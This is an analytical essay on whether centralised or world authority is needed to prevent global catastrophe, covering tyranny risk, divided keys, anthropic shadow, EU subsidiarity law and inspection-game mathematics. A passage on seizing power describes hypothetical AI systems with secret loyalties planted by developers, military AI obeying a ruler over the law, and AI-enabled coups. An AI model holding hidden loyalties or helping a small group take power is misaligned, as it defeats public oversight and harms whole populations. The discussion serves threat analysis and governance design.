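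A simple model shows how much outside pressure could matter. Suppose that each year a free country has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 3 per cent chance of ending. In the long run, the country spends 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or a quarter, of its time under tyranny. Now suppose that a world government is just as likely to become a tyranny but, without outside pressure, a world tyranny has only a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year. The world then spends 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or 91 per cent, of its time under tyranny. Even if a constitution made tyranny ten times less likely to begin, the share would still be half.

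North Korea is a reason to doubt that outside pressure in a world of many countries reliably ends tyranny. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 beside a much richer and freer South Korea, partly by controlling what North Koreans learn and whether they can leave. Its rule also shows that a tyranny can last for generations without new technology.

A single authority could also spread an honest mistake to the whole world. The Great Leap Forward's farming policies caused a famine in China, but other countries didn't have to adopt them. A world agriculture ministry with the same beliefs could have caused famine everywhere, with no unaffected countries left to send food or show that other policies worked better.

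### Does concentrated power create the original danger?

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies the collapse of societies, thinks concentrated power also creates the dangers that an authority is supposed to prevent. In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he blames nuclear weapons, climate change and AI on a few rich, secretive groups, which he calls "agents of doom", rather than on human nature. His remedy is to give ordinary people more power. In a talk reported by Stanford University (2026), he argued that democracy makes societies more durable. In *Democratising Risk*, he and Carla Zoe Cremer also ask researchers to make judgements about existential risk more democratic.

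Kemp is largely right about who built nuclear weapons and who leads in AI. His explanation fits climate change less well, since billions of people buy the fuel, and it would not fit a virus that any competent biologist could make. The groups he blames were mostly competing with one another. The superpowers built huge arsenals because each feared the other, and a world authority that ended their rivalry might have removed the reason to build them. Kemp's examples are therefore better evidence against secretive power within competing states and companies than against every form of central control. If he is right, public scrutiny may reduce both parts of the total risk.

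### Seizing power with AI

Rulers have always needed many people to obey them. A plot that needs hundreds of people is likely to leak. But if AI does most of the work and the plot needs only three people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, it has a 97 per cent chance of staying secret. Soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but machines may obey it.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes several ways a small group could use AI to take over a government. A president could order military AI to obey him instead of the law. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that carry over into later systems, including military ones. Hackers could take control of many weapons at once. A group could also gain power gradually, by controlling most of the economy or the AI systems people rely on for news and advice. If a government got its revenue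 from AI companies instead of workers, it would have less reason to care what workers wanted.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that even established democracies could be vulnerable to such coups, and recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The risk is especially high for an authority that bans everyone else from using the most capable systems but uses them to enforce the ban, because its leaders then have the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

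This threat is still hypothetical. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and most powerful people would have strong reasons to resist one. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that competition might keep AI widely available and spread power more evenly. But anyone planning an authority meant to last for decades can't assume that its staff will always be humans who can refuse an order.

### Would fewer controllers be safer?

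Some people argue that if humanity builds superintelligence, it would be safer for very few people to control it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* supplies a premise for this view. If many people had AI that could rapidly improve itself and invent weapons, whoever attacked first would probably win, so peaceful people could lose to the most vicious. If each controller had an independent 2 per cent chance of ruining the world, having 50 controllers would raise the risk to 64 per cent. To prevent an attack, somebody would have to watch all 50 closely, which would concentrate power anyway.

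According to a 2026 argument, absolute power might also make its holder kinder. Past rulers were often cruel because they needed other people's labour, feared that rivals would kill them and listened to flatterers. A person with an obedient superintelligence would have none of these problems. They could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and could ask for honest advice whenever they wanted. Most people wish others more good than harm, so even a fairly selfish ruler might be generous. Over centuries of safety and reflection, the ruler might also become a better person.

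This argument is serious because it explains why the historical link between power and cruelty might not hold, but its assumptions about motives are doubtful. People who win a struggle for absolute power are not a random sample, and the struggle may reward ruthlessness. Leopold II governed Belgium as a constitutional king, accountable to Belgians, while his private regime in the Congo used forced labour and terror on people who could not hold him to account. A defender of the argument can answer that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a superintelligence would supply everything he wanted. But it could not make people sincerely admire him or share his religion. A ruler who no longer needs people's labour also has less reason to keep them alive.

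The hope that AI would give rulers honest advice is also weak, because rulers could demand an AI that agrees with them, just as they have often preferred flattering ministers. Safety does not clearly lead to moral growth either, since a comfortable person may have no reason to question anything.

Even a defender of the argument puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 per cent, depending on who takes control. If the tolerated risk is 1 per cent, almost all of that range is too high. This writer prefers a single controller to widespread access, but would rather slow AI development down. The comparison also leaves out control by a committee whose members must agree before anyone can use the system.

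### Divided keys and mutual restraint

Suppose five people hold keys to an emergency power. Each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting to abuse it and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to use it in a real emergency.

| Keys needed | Chance of abuse | Chance of failing to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

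Requiring three keys works well if abuse and inaction are equally bad. The UN Security Council's vetoes put it close to the bottom row. An authority could also require different numbers of keys for different actions. One key might be enough to pause an experiment for a day, because a mistake would do little harm, while the use of force might require four. Requiring more keys doesn't help much if the keyholders belong to the same party or rely on the same AI adviser, because they could all fail together.

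Daniel Deudney, who proposes dividing authority over weapons of mass destruction, builds a wider theory on similar ideas in *Bounding Power* (2007). He thinks people need protection from both anarchy, in which nobody restrains violence, and hierarchy, in which nobody restrains the ruler. As weapons become more destructive, anarchy becomes intolerable over larger areas, and nuclear weapons have made it intolerable worldwide. His solution is "negarchy", a system whose members bind one another so tightly that none can attack or rule the rest.

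His main historical example is the United States before the Civil War. The states kept their own militias, the federal army was small, and the Constitution divided power between several branches. This arrangement prevented both a dictatorship and regular wars between the states for about 70 years. But it also protected slavery and ended in a war that killed more than 600,000 people. The example shows that states can restrain one another without a ruler, but not that the arrangement is just or permanent.

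Mutual restraint works better for nuclear weapons than for biological weapons that are easy to make. Two governments can count each other's missiles and keep warheads away from launchers, so that an attack would take days to prepare and others would notice the preparations. A person working alone in a laboratory isn't a party to that agreement, so each government would still have to police its own citizens.

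### Limits on what an authority can do and learn

A narrow mandate is safer if the authority's equipment is useful for little else. The cameras in Bostrom's Panopticon could be used against a trade union, whereas a radiation detector that finds plutonium would be of little use. When a threat has a chokepoint, the authority is therefore easier to limit, and its job is easier too.

Expiry dates are a weaker safeguard. Kemp's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (CSER, 2021) describes how politicians reach for more power in a crisis. Nona Mamulashvili, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, warns that temporary surveillance almost never disappears afterwards. If a parliament votes on a power every two years and has a 95 per cent chance of renewing it each time, the power has a 60 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. Requiring a two-thirds vote to renew would make expiry more likely, but the power might lapse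 while the danger remained. Bjørnskov and Voigt's study of disasters suggests that governments may also use an emergency as a pretext.

Some checks can reveal a violation without revealing much else. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way for inspectors to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine while its owner keeps the design secret. The owner loads each radiation detector with a hidden count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total, apart from random variation. If a detector should record 300 particles and the agreed total is 1,000, the owner loads it with 700. Because the totals match, the inspectors learn nothing about a genuine warhead's shape. A fake produces uneven totals. The inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on the warhead and which on a trusted one,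 so the owner can't safely load false counts.

This works because both sides can agree in advance on what a genuine warhead is. A dangerous experiment or a suspicious conversation is much harder to define, and a system that recognises one forbidden thing can often be adapted to recognise another. Such checks therefore protect people only if the authority can't secretly change what they detect.

### The nightwatchman

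Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies the idea of a narrow mandate to an extreme case, a future in which humanity settles other stars. If one settlement built something that could destroy the universe, punishment afterwards would be useless, and help from another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive. Forethought therefore proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI that no settler could defeat. The term "nightwatchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and their property and does nothing else.

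The nightwatchman would enforce only a few rules. Settlers could not seize other people's resources, destroy the universe, create suffering on an astronomical scale, or launch a spacecraft without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. Otherwise they could govern themselves however they liked. Despite this narrow scope, the nightwatchman would have unlimited power to override the settlers and might have to monitor every large factory around their star.

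Forethought admits that the proposal could lock in a bad code, and that a fault shared by every nightwatchman could endanger all the settlements. Using different designs would make a shared fault less likely, but would raise the chance that at least one nightwatchman was flawed. If ten designs each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all ten were flawed would be negligible, but the chance that at least one was would be 9.6 per cent. If a single settlement could destroy the universe, one flawed design might be enough to let that happen. Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. This would end the surveillance but leave nobody to prevent extreme suffering.

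The proposal depends on strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Forethought would "probably oppose" the proposal without such guarantees, and thinks nobody should trust any present government with this power. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provable limits. But the nightwatchman would also accept new rules from a legitimate authority, for example after somebody discovered another way to destroy the universe. Even if the nightwatchman provably obeyed its code, the settlers would still be at risk from anyone who gained the power to rewrite it.

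## Can evidence settle the question when the catastrophe has not happened?

Nobody has tried a world government or a High-tech Panopticon, and the catastrophes they would guard against have not happened. Researchers therefore can't compare worlds with such an authority to worlds without one, but they can test parts of the argument for creating one.

### Testing the argument in parts

The claim that only a world authority can prevent some catastrophe depends on several smaller claims. For an engineered pandemic, these might be that very many people could make the virus, that no scarce material or supplier would stop them, that only close surveillance would detect them, and that some governments would refuse to police their own citizens even under sanctions. Researchers can investigate all of these without waiting for a pandemic. They can count the people with the right skills and equipment,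 place test orders with DNA suppliers to see which ones notice, and study how governments have responded to sanctions.

Suppose someone gives each of the four claims an independent 70 per cent chance of being true. The argument needs all four, so its chance of being sound is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. Confirming one claim raises this to 34 per cent, while refuting one lowers it to zero. A single good test could therefore show that the argument is unsound, although a world authority might still be necessary for another reason.

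Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. A vulnerability to easily made nuclear bombs would open when somebody discovered how to make them, and close when protection became affordable. Engineers can check whether such protection exists yet, so a claim about one danger at one time is much easier to test than a claim about every technology that could ever exist.

Past claims that centralised power was needed to prevent catastrophe are easiest to check if they gave a date. Russell's forecast, which was for the end of the century, is therefore easier to check than Baruch's warning, which had no date.

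However, these tests leave out how many people would destroy civilisation if they could, which is the hardest quantity to measure. If access to a weapon, willingness to use it, the frequency of attempts and the chance of success could each lie anywhere in a tenfold range, the yearly number of catastrophes could vary 10,000-fold. Experiments might pin down access and the chance of success, but a hundredfold range would remain because no experiment can reveal how many people are willing.

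### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

Another approach is to look at how often the catastrophe has happened. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the yearly risk p was constant, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war was (1 − p)⁸¹. At 95 per cent confidence, the record is compatible with any value of p that gave this outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. By an approximation called the rule of three, the highest such value is 3 divided by the number of years, or about 3.7 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of a century without nuclear war is about 2 per cent.

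| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Almost 100% |

The absence of nuclear war so far is strong evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year, but it barely distinguishes a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent. Someone who would tolerate no more than a 1 per cent risk over a century could accept only the lower figure. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 years without a nuclear war to show that the risk was that low.

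Bayesian statisticians start with an opinion about the risk and revise it using the historical record. With so little data, the starting opinion strongly affects the result. Somebody who began by treating every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would now put the chance of nuclear war in the next century at 55 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, gives more weight to very low and very high risks. With the same record, it gives a chance of 33 per cent.

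Comparing two regimes is even harder. If a treaty halved the annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, almost 600 years of peace would have to pass before that record was 20 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one.

These calculations also assume that the risk was constant, although it was surely higher in October 1962 than in 1995. Near misses provide some extra evidence, but somebody has to judge how close each one came to war. Not every nuclear war would meet Bostrom's threshold for catastrophe, since one that destroyed two cities would kill far fewer than 15 per cent of humanity.

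### Do survivors see a biased record?

A past without such a catastrophe may be even less reassuring than it looks, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate such risks from their own past will therefore underestimate them. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that would have left no observers.

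Their example is a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given million years and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption leaves 550 that still have people, and only 50 of them, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took that as the true rate would put the risk at about 9 per cent instead of 50, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5.

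If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, the factor is (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record can't support a confident estimate of the risk of an event that would certainly kill everyone.

Ćirković and colleagues criticise a well-known argument for the safety of particle colliders. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays with more energy than any collider could produce have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues object that if the rays had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to discuss it. They prefer a calculation by Max Tegmark and Bostrom, who used the ages of planets to estimate that such a disaster happens less than once in a billion years in the Milky Way.

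The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that no correction is needed. He agrees that survivors tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true risk would suggest. But their long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and he argues that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose people look back over 11 periods of a million years each, find one eruption, and ask whether the risk per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. The chance of exactly one eruption is about 0.5 per cent if the risk is 1 in 2, and about 39 per cent if it is 1 in 11. Their chance of surviving that eruption was 0.1, so both figures must be multiplied by 0.1, which cancels out of the ratio between them. The record is therefore about 72 times as likely under the lower risk, just as it would be if eruptions were harmless.

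Thomas compares this to a dog that sometimes barks when a coin lands heads. Once the owner has counted the heads, the dog's silence adds no information about the coin. He also imagines a Martian who watches Earth's history from safety. Unlike a human, the Martian could have observed humanity's extinction, but both now have essentially the same evidence and should reach the same estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar criticism.

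Thomas has the better argument, because an estimate should depend on the evidence people have, not on what they would have been unable to see. He expects some philosophers to disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. But the dispute hardly affects estimates for catastrophes that meet Bostrom's threshold. If one killed 15 per cent of humanity, the other 85 per cent would remember it. Even if Q were 0.85, the formula would raise an estimate by at most 18 per cent, for example from 1 per cent a year to 1.18 per cent.

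Both sides agree that the distant past is little help in estimating the risks from new technologies. Humans have survived natural dangers for about 200,000 years. According to a calculation that Thomas discusses, this survival is about a million times more likely if the natural extinction risk is 1 in 100 million a year than if it is 7 in 100,000. But nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century, and engineered viruses for even less time.

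### New weapons and attackers who adapt

To estimate a risk from past cases, researchers need a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to the new one. As far as Bostrom can tell, no human civilisation has ever destroyed itself with its own inventions. But he suggests that the European inventions that made it possible to cross oceans and use force overseas were a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. The record is therefore much worse if the reference class includes everyone an invention reached, rather than only the civilisations that made it.

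New technology can also make old cases less relevant. Aum Shinrikyo's failures are good evidence of what a cult could do with 1990s biology, but much weaker evidence of what a similar group could do with better equipment and an AI adviser.

Attackers, unlike volcanoes, also respond to defences. Screening of DNA orders could have an excellent record for years and then stop almost nobody once attackers learned which suppliers did not screen.

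A defence can even create a new danger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out and deliberately crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may still have saved more lives than were lost because of them, but this danger was hard to foresee from past hijackings.

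Evidence about physical limits, such as a nuclear bomb's need for scarce material, stays valid for longer than evidence about how often people attack. Claims about chokepoints are therefore easier to support than claims about how many people would start a pandemic.

### How much risk is too much?

Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not show whether a regime was sufficient, because sufficiency also depends on how much risk people will tolerate. If one person tolerates a 1 per cent risk over a century and another only 0.1 per cent, no evidence about the danger can show which of them is right.

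Governments do set such limits for ordinary dangers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive says an industrial activity should expose members of the public to a yearly risk of death of no more than 1 in 10,000, and it regards 1 in a million as low enough to need little further action. The first figure is equivalent to a risk of about 1 per cent per century. But the regulator chose it for accidents that kill a few people while society carries on, and many people would want a much stricter limit for an event that could kill a billion at once.

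The period a risk limit covers also matters. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises researchers for focusing on the cumulative risk over a very long future instead of the risk in each period. The paper argues that correcting this and two other mistakes makes reducing existential risk much less valuable than leading estimates suggest. A limit of 1 per cent per century allows a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over 10,000 years, but a limit of 1 per cent over 10,000 years allows only about 0.01 per cent per century, which might require far more authority today. Choosing between these limits also requires a moral judgement about how much people owe to distant generations.

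### Who has to prove the case?

The evidence is so weak that whichever side bears the burden of proof will probably lose the argument. Supporters of a world authority can't rule out every alternative to it, and opponents would need a 30,000-year record to show that a weaker regime is safe enough.

The burden of proof could reasonably fall on either side. Supporters of centralised power want to take freedom away from people who have done nothing wrong, and a mistake might be impossible to undo. But societies also expect people who endanger others to show that what they do is safe, as drug companies must before they sell a medicine, and a government that refuses to let anyone inspect its laboratories may be endangering the whole world.

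Bostrom expects that even people very suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. He is probably right, but this leaves open how sure they should be that it is necessary.

A power is worth having only if it removes more risk than it adds, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence for more dangerous powers. A power that adds a 5 per cent risk can be justified only by a danger that is more than 5 per cent likely, which is 50 times the threshold for a power that adds 0.1 per cent. Proof beyond reasonable doubt would therefore be too strict a standard for licensing DNA suppliers, and the mere possibility of a catastrophe would be far too weak a reason to watch everybody.

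### Precaution on both sides

The precautionary principle is meant for decisions that can't wait for proof. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A supporter of a world authority can make the same argument for acting against engineered pandemics, which could do irreversible damage long before anyone had proved how likely they were.

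Opponents of a central authority can also invoke the precautionary principle. A lasting world tyranny would be serious and irreversible too, so by the same reasoning people should refuse to create the authority without waiting for proof that it will become tyrannical. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle are paralysing because they forbid both acting and not acting.

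Precaution is still useful for choosing between measures. Cleaner indoor air reduces the danger from pandemics without making tyranny more likely, and a power that lapses after a year is safer to try than a permanent one. But if every measure strong enough to prevent the catastrophe also increases the risk of tyranny, precaution isn't enough, and people have to compare the two risks.

### The European Union's subsidiarity test

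Under the European Union's principle of subsidiarity, in areas where the EU shares power with its member states, it may act only if they cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the EU could achieve it better. A protocol to the EU treaties requires the EU to justify such action using qualitative and, wherever possible, quantitative indicators.

The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) gives an example. The Commission, which proposes EU laws, wanted common rules for information services on rivers and canals, and the Swedish parliament objected. The Commission argued that over 75 per cent of inland navigation in the EU crosses a border. This figure shows that countries need to coordinate, but not that they need the EU to do it, since the states along the Rhine have had their own commission for two centuries.

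National parliaments have eight weeks to send such an objection, called a reasoned opinion. Each country has two votes. If the objections to a proposal reach a third of all votes, or a quarter for police and criminal justice, the Commission must reconsider the proposal and explain its decision. Parliaments have triggered this "yellow card" only three times. In 2012 the Commission withdrew a proposal on the right to strike, though it denied that the proposal broke the subsidiarity rule. It kept the other two proposals, on a European public prosecutor and on workers posted abroad, and versions of both became law.

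Parliaments sent more than 80 reasoned opinions in 2013 but only 14 in 2024, six of them from Sweden. No proposal in 2024 drew more than six votes of objection, and a yellow card normally takes 18. Parliaments are still interested in EU laws, and sent 453 opinions of all kinds in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU parliaments submit record opinions as subsidiarity debate intensifies in 2025*. They may object less on subsidiarity because the Commission now respects the rule, or because they have learned that objecting rarely changes anything.

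Some politicians believe the second explanation. The ECR Group, a conservative group in the European Parliament, complains that the Commission has "legislated first and justified subsidiarity later". A conference of national parliaments asked for a lower yellow-card threshold, but Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change* reports that the Commission opposed the idea.

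The EU's Court of Justice has been just as reluctant to intervene, and has never struck down a law for breaching subsidiarity. In 2024 the French National Assembly became the first national parliament to challenge a law on those grounds, after Marine Le Pen and 87 members of parliament pushed for it, according to Courthouse News. They objected to a law that requires EU countries to help other member countries under pressure from migration, partly by relocating asylum seekers.

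The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026) summarises the advice that Advocate General Ćapeta gave the judges in June. She wants EU institutions to give specific reasons for each law instead of a standard formula, and she doesn't think a desire for uniform rules is enough. But she found the reasons for this law sound, said the National Assembly had offered no argument to refute them, and recommended dismissing the case. The judges need not follow her advice. If they do, the EU will formally bear the burden of proof, but a challenger will have to disprove any plausible reasons it gives.

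Ćapeta's point about uniform rules applies equally to catastrophes. If the aim is a single worldwide standard for AI, the result of the test is decided in advance, because only a worldwide body can achieve that. But national laws, export controls and better defences might also work if the aim is to keep the risk below 1 per cent a century.

The EU has also lost a case for lack of evidence under a different principle, proportionality, which forbids it to go further than its aim requires. In October 2024 the Court of Justice annulled a rule that made haulage companies return their lorries to their home country every eight weeks. Lawmakers had added the rule during negotiations and couldn't show what data they had based it on. The court didn't have to decide whether the rule went too far, because the lawmakers hadn't shown that they had checked this themselves.

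A court could apply the same method to an authority meant to prevent catastrophe. Judges can't determine whether worldwide surveillance is necessary, but they can ask whether officials studied weaker measures and what they found. This would stop careless extensions of power. It would work less well against officials who wrote a careful but mistaken assessment, particularly if no past catastrophe could prove them wrong.

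Requirements for evidence are also easiest to avoid in an emergency. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making* describes three complaints about proposals, including one on migrant smuggling, that the Commission labelled "urgent" to skip parts of its usual process, such as public consultations and impact assessments. The EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that the Commission had not properly justified the urgency and asked it to define the term. A body that exists to prevent catastrophe could call almost any decision urgent, so it would need a strict definition of urgency from the start and a duty to produce the missing evidence soon after it acts.

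## How could the minimum be estimated in practice?

If officials had to show that weaker measures would not be enough, they would need a way to compare weaker and stronger ones, and no standard method exists for catastrophes. The procedure below combines techniques that weapons inspectors, engineers and forecasters already use separately.

1. Fix the catastrophe, the period and the tolerated risk.
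2. List the routes by which the catastrophe could happen, and estimate the risk from each under existing arrangements.
3. List candidate regimes, including weak ones.
4. Estimate how far each regime would cut the risk from each route.
5. Add up the risk that each regime leaves, and discard any regime that exceeds the tolerated level.
6. Try removing powers from the regimes that pass, and keep those from which no power can go without the regime failing.
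7. Change the uncertain inputs to see which of them alter the answer.
8. Write down in advance which observations would alter it.

Even the first step can take years. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement left "timely detection" and "significant quantities" undefined. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of technical experts worked on the problem for several years and decided that the quantity, the time, the risk of detection and the probability of a false alarm all needed numbers.

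The fourth step is the hardest, and the best method depends on the route. Game theory is useful for modelling governments that weigh gains against penalties, and sampling theory is useful for planning inspections. Officials can rehearse some measures, but they will have to rely on expert judgement for the rest.

### When do inspections deter cheating?

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between an inspector and someone who might gain by breaking the rules. The field began with arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also describes its uses in auditing and environmental monitoring.

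Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple version. A state gets nothing extra if it keeps a treaty, gains d if it cheats undetected and loses b if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings an average of (1 − p) × d − p × b. The state does better to comply when this is negative, which means that

p > d ÷ (d + b)

The chance of detection must therefore exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. It must exceed 20 per cent if the penalty is four times the gain, and 80 per cent if the penalty is a quarter of the gain. Harsh penalties mean that a regime can work with less intrusive inspections, so this is one reason a threat may have several minimal regimes.

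False alarms raise the chance of detection needed to deter violations, because they hurt states that comply. If a state gains 1 by violating the rules, the penalty is 4, and a state that complies has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, which would lose it 1, the chance of detection must exceed 22 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without false alarms.

Keeping the timing of inspections secret lowers the penalty needed to deter cheating. Suppose inspectors make one surprise check during the year and a thorough one at the end, both of which always detect cheating, and the state gains more the longer it cheats. If the state can see when the surprise check happens, the inspectors should make it halfway through the year. The state can then cheat for six months before or after the check, so the penalty must exceed half of what a full year of cheating would bring. If the state must decide when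 to start cheating without knowing when the check will come, Avenhaus's formula lowers that share from half to about 37 per cent.

Avenhaus also applies the theory to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. If the fine is 20 times the fare, inspectors need to check 5 per cent of passengers, and the fines should just cover the cost of the checks. Munich's actual figures roughly fitted the recommended rate, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason was that habitual fare dodgers learned to recognise the inspectors. He warns that even someone who has studied many of these games can hardly predict the result of a slightly different one.

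*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause in AI development by two rival countries. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race, while a country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so a detection probability of about 32 per cent is enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time.

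A regime that deters a calculating government can therefore be far too weak to stop a reckless one. Limiting a cheat's chance of success to 1 per cent would take about 12 times as much monitoring. On Gan's figures, that is more than either country would accept. The most they would accept gives only a 49 per cent chance of detection at the start of the pause.

The pause also requires more monitoring over time, because increasing computing power would let a secret project by the country that is behind catch up faster. Such a project would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. Both countries would find the agreement worth its cost until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about month 32, and doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start. Gan chose the inputs as illustrations, so the dates are not forecasts.

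### How many sites must inspectors visit?

Suppose 10 of 1,000 declared sites host illicit activity and inspectors always recognise it when they visit. If they choose n sites at random, the chance that they miss all ten is approximately (1 − n ÷ 1,000)¹⁰. They must visit about 205 sites to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten.

The result depends heavily on how many sites the cheat needs. If only one site is illicit, the same 205 visits have a 20.5 per cent chance of finding it, and a 90 per cent chance would take 900 visits. The inspectors' skill also matters. If there are ten illicit sites but inspectors recognise one only half the time, 205 visits have about a 66 per cent chance of detecting at least one.

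The IAEA uses the same kind of calculation for nuclear material. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, explain that a cheat can take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many. Small losses are harder to measure, but spreading them across many containers gives inspectors more chances to pick one with something missing. The IAEA assumes that the cheat will choose the approach least likely to be detected. In an invented but realistic example, an enrichment plant had 1,800 cylinders of three types, and inspectors made 137 measurements. A cheat who took about a fifth of the required amount from depleted uranium and the rest from enriched uranium had only an 11.2 per cent chance of being detected.

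Anyone comparing regimes should assume that a cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect, because averaging over all possible methods would make inspections look more reliable than they are. Random sampling covers only sites on the inspectors' list, so the estimate must include a separate probability that intelligence agencies or whistleblowers will reveal a hidden site.

### Testing a regime before relying on it

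In an adversarial test, people with permission play the attacker. For a test published in 2024, MIT researchers used simple tricks to order DNA fragments that someone could use to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, and several commercial suppliers sold them. One such failure shows that a supplier's screening has gaps, but it takes many successes to show that the screening is reliable. If it stops all of 20 test orders, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it stops at least 99 per cent of such orders would take about 300 orders without a failure, and the testers would have to be as inventive as real attackers.

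Trial inspections can supply the other main input, how often inspectors recognise a violation that is in front of them. A host country could hide a mock violation in one of several volunteered plants and see whether the inspectors found it. Tests like this work best when there is something physical to measure. For the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, experts developed a detector that distinguished types of missile by the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

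Crisis exercises can measure how quickly officials reach a binding decision after an invented warning, such as a report of an unfamiliar virus in three cities. Officials probably decide faster in an exercise than they would in a real emergency, because nobody is risking a career or a war. An authority that takes two weeks in an exercise is therefore unlikely to take two days in a real emergency.

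Nuclear weapons provide far more experience to draw on than anything else. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, over more than 50 years. It finds only two major non-nuclear ones since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a now-abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Estimates for AI or biology will therefore depend much more on expert judgement.

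### What experts can add

In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see one another's answers and reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used it with 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, but experts estimated probabilities only for those they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years.

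They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts. The average probabilities of catastrophic harm for four of the risks were:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
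| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic harm. Even with pragmatic mitigations, all 24 still had a probability of at least 5 per cent. These figures should not be added together, because a single disaster could fall under several of the risks.

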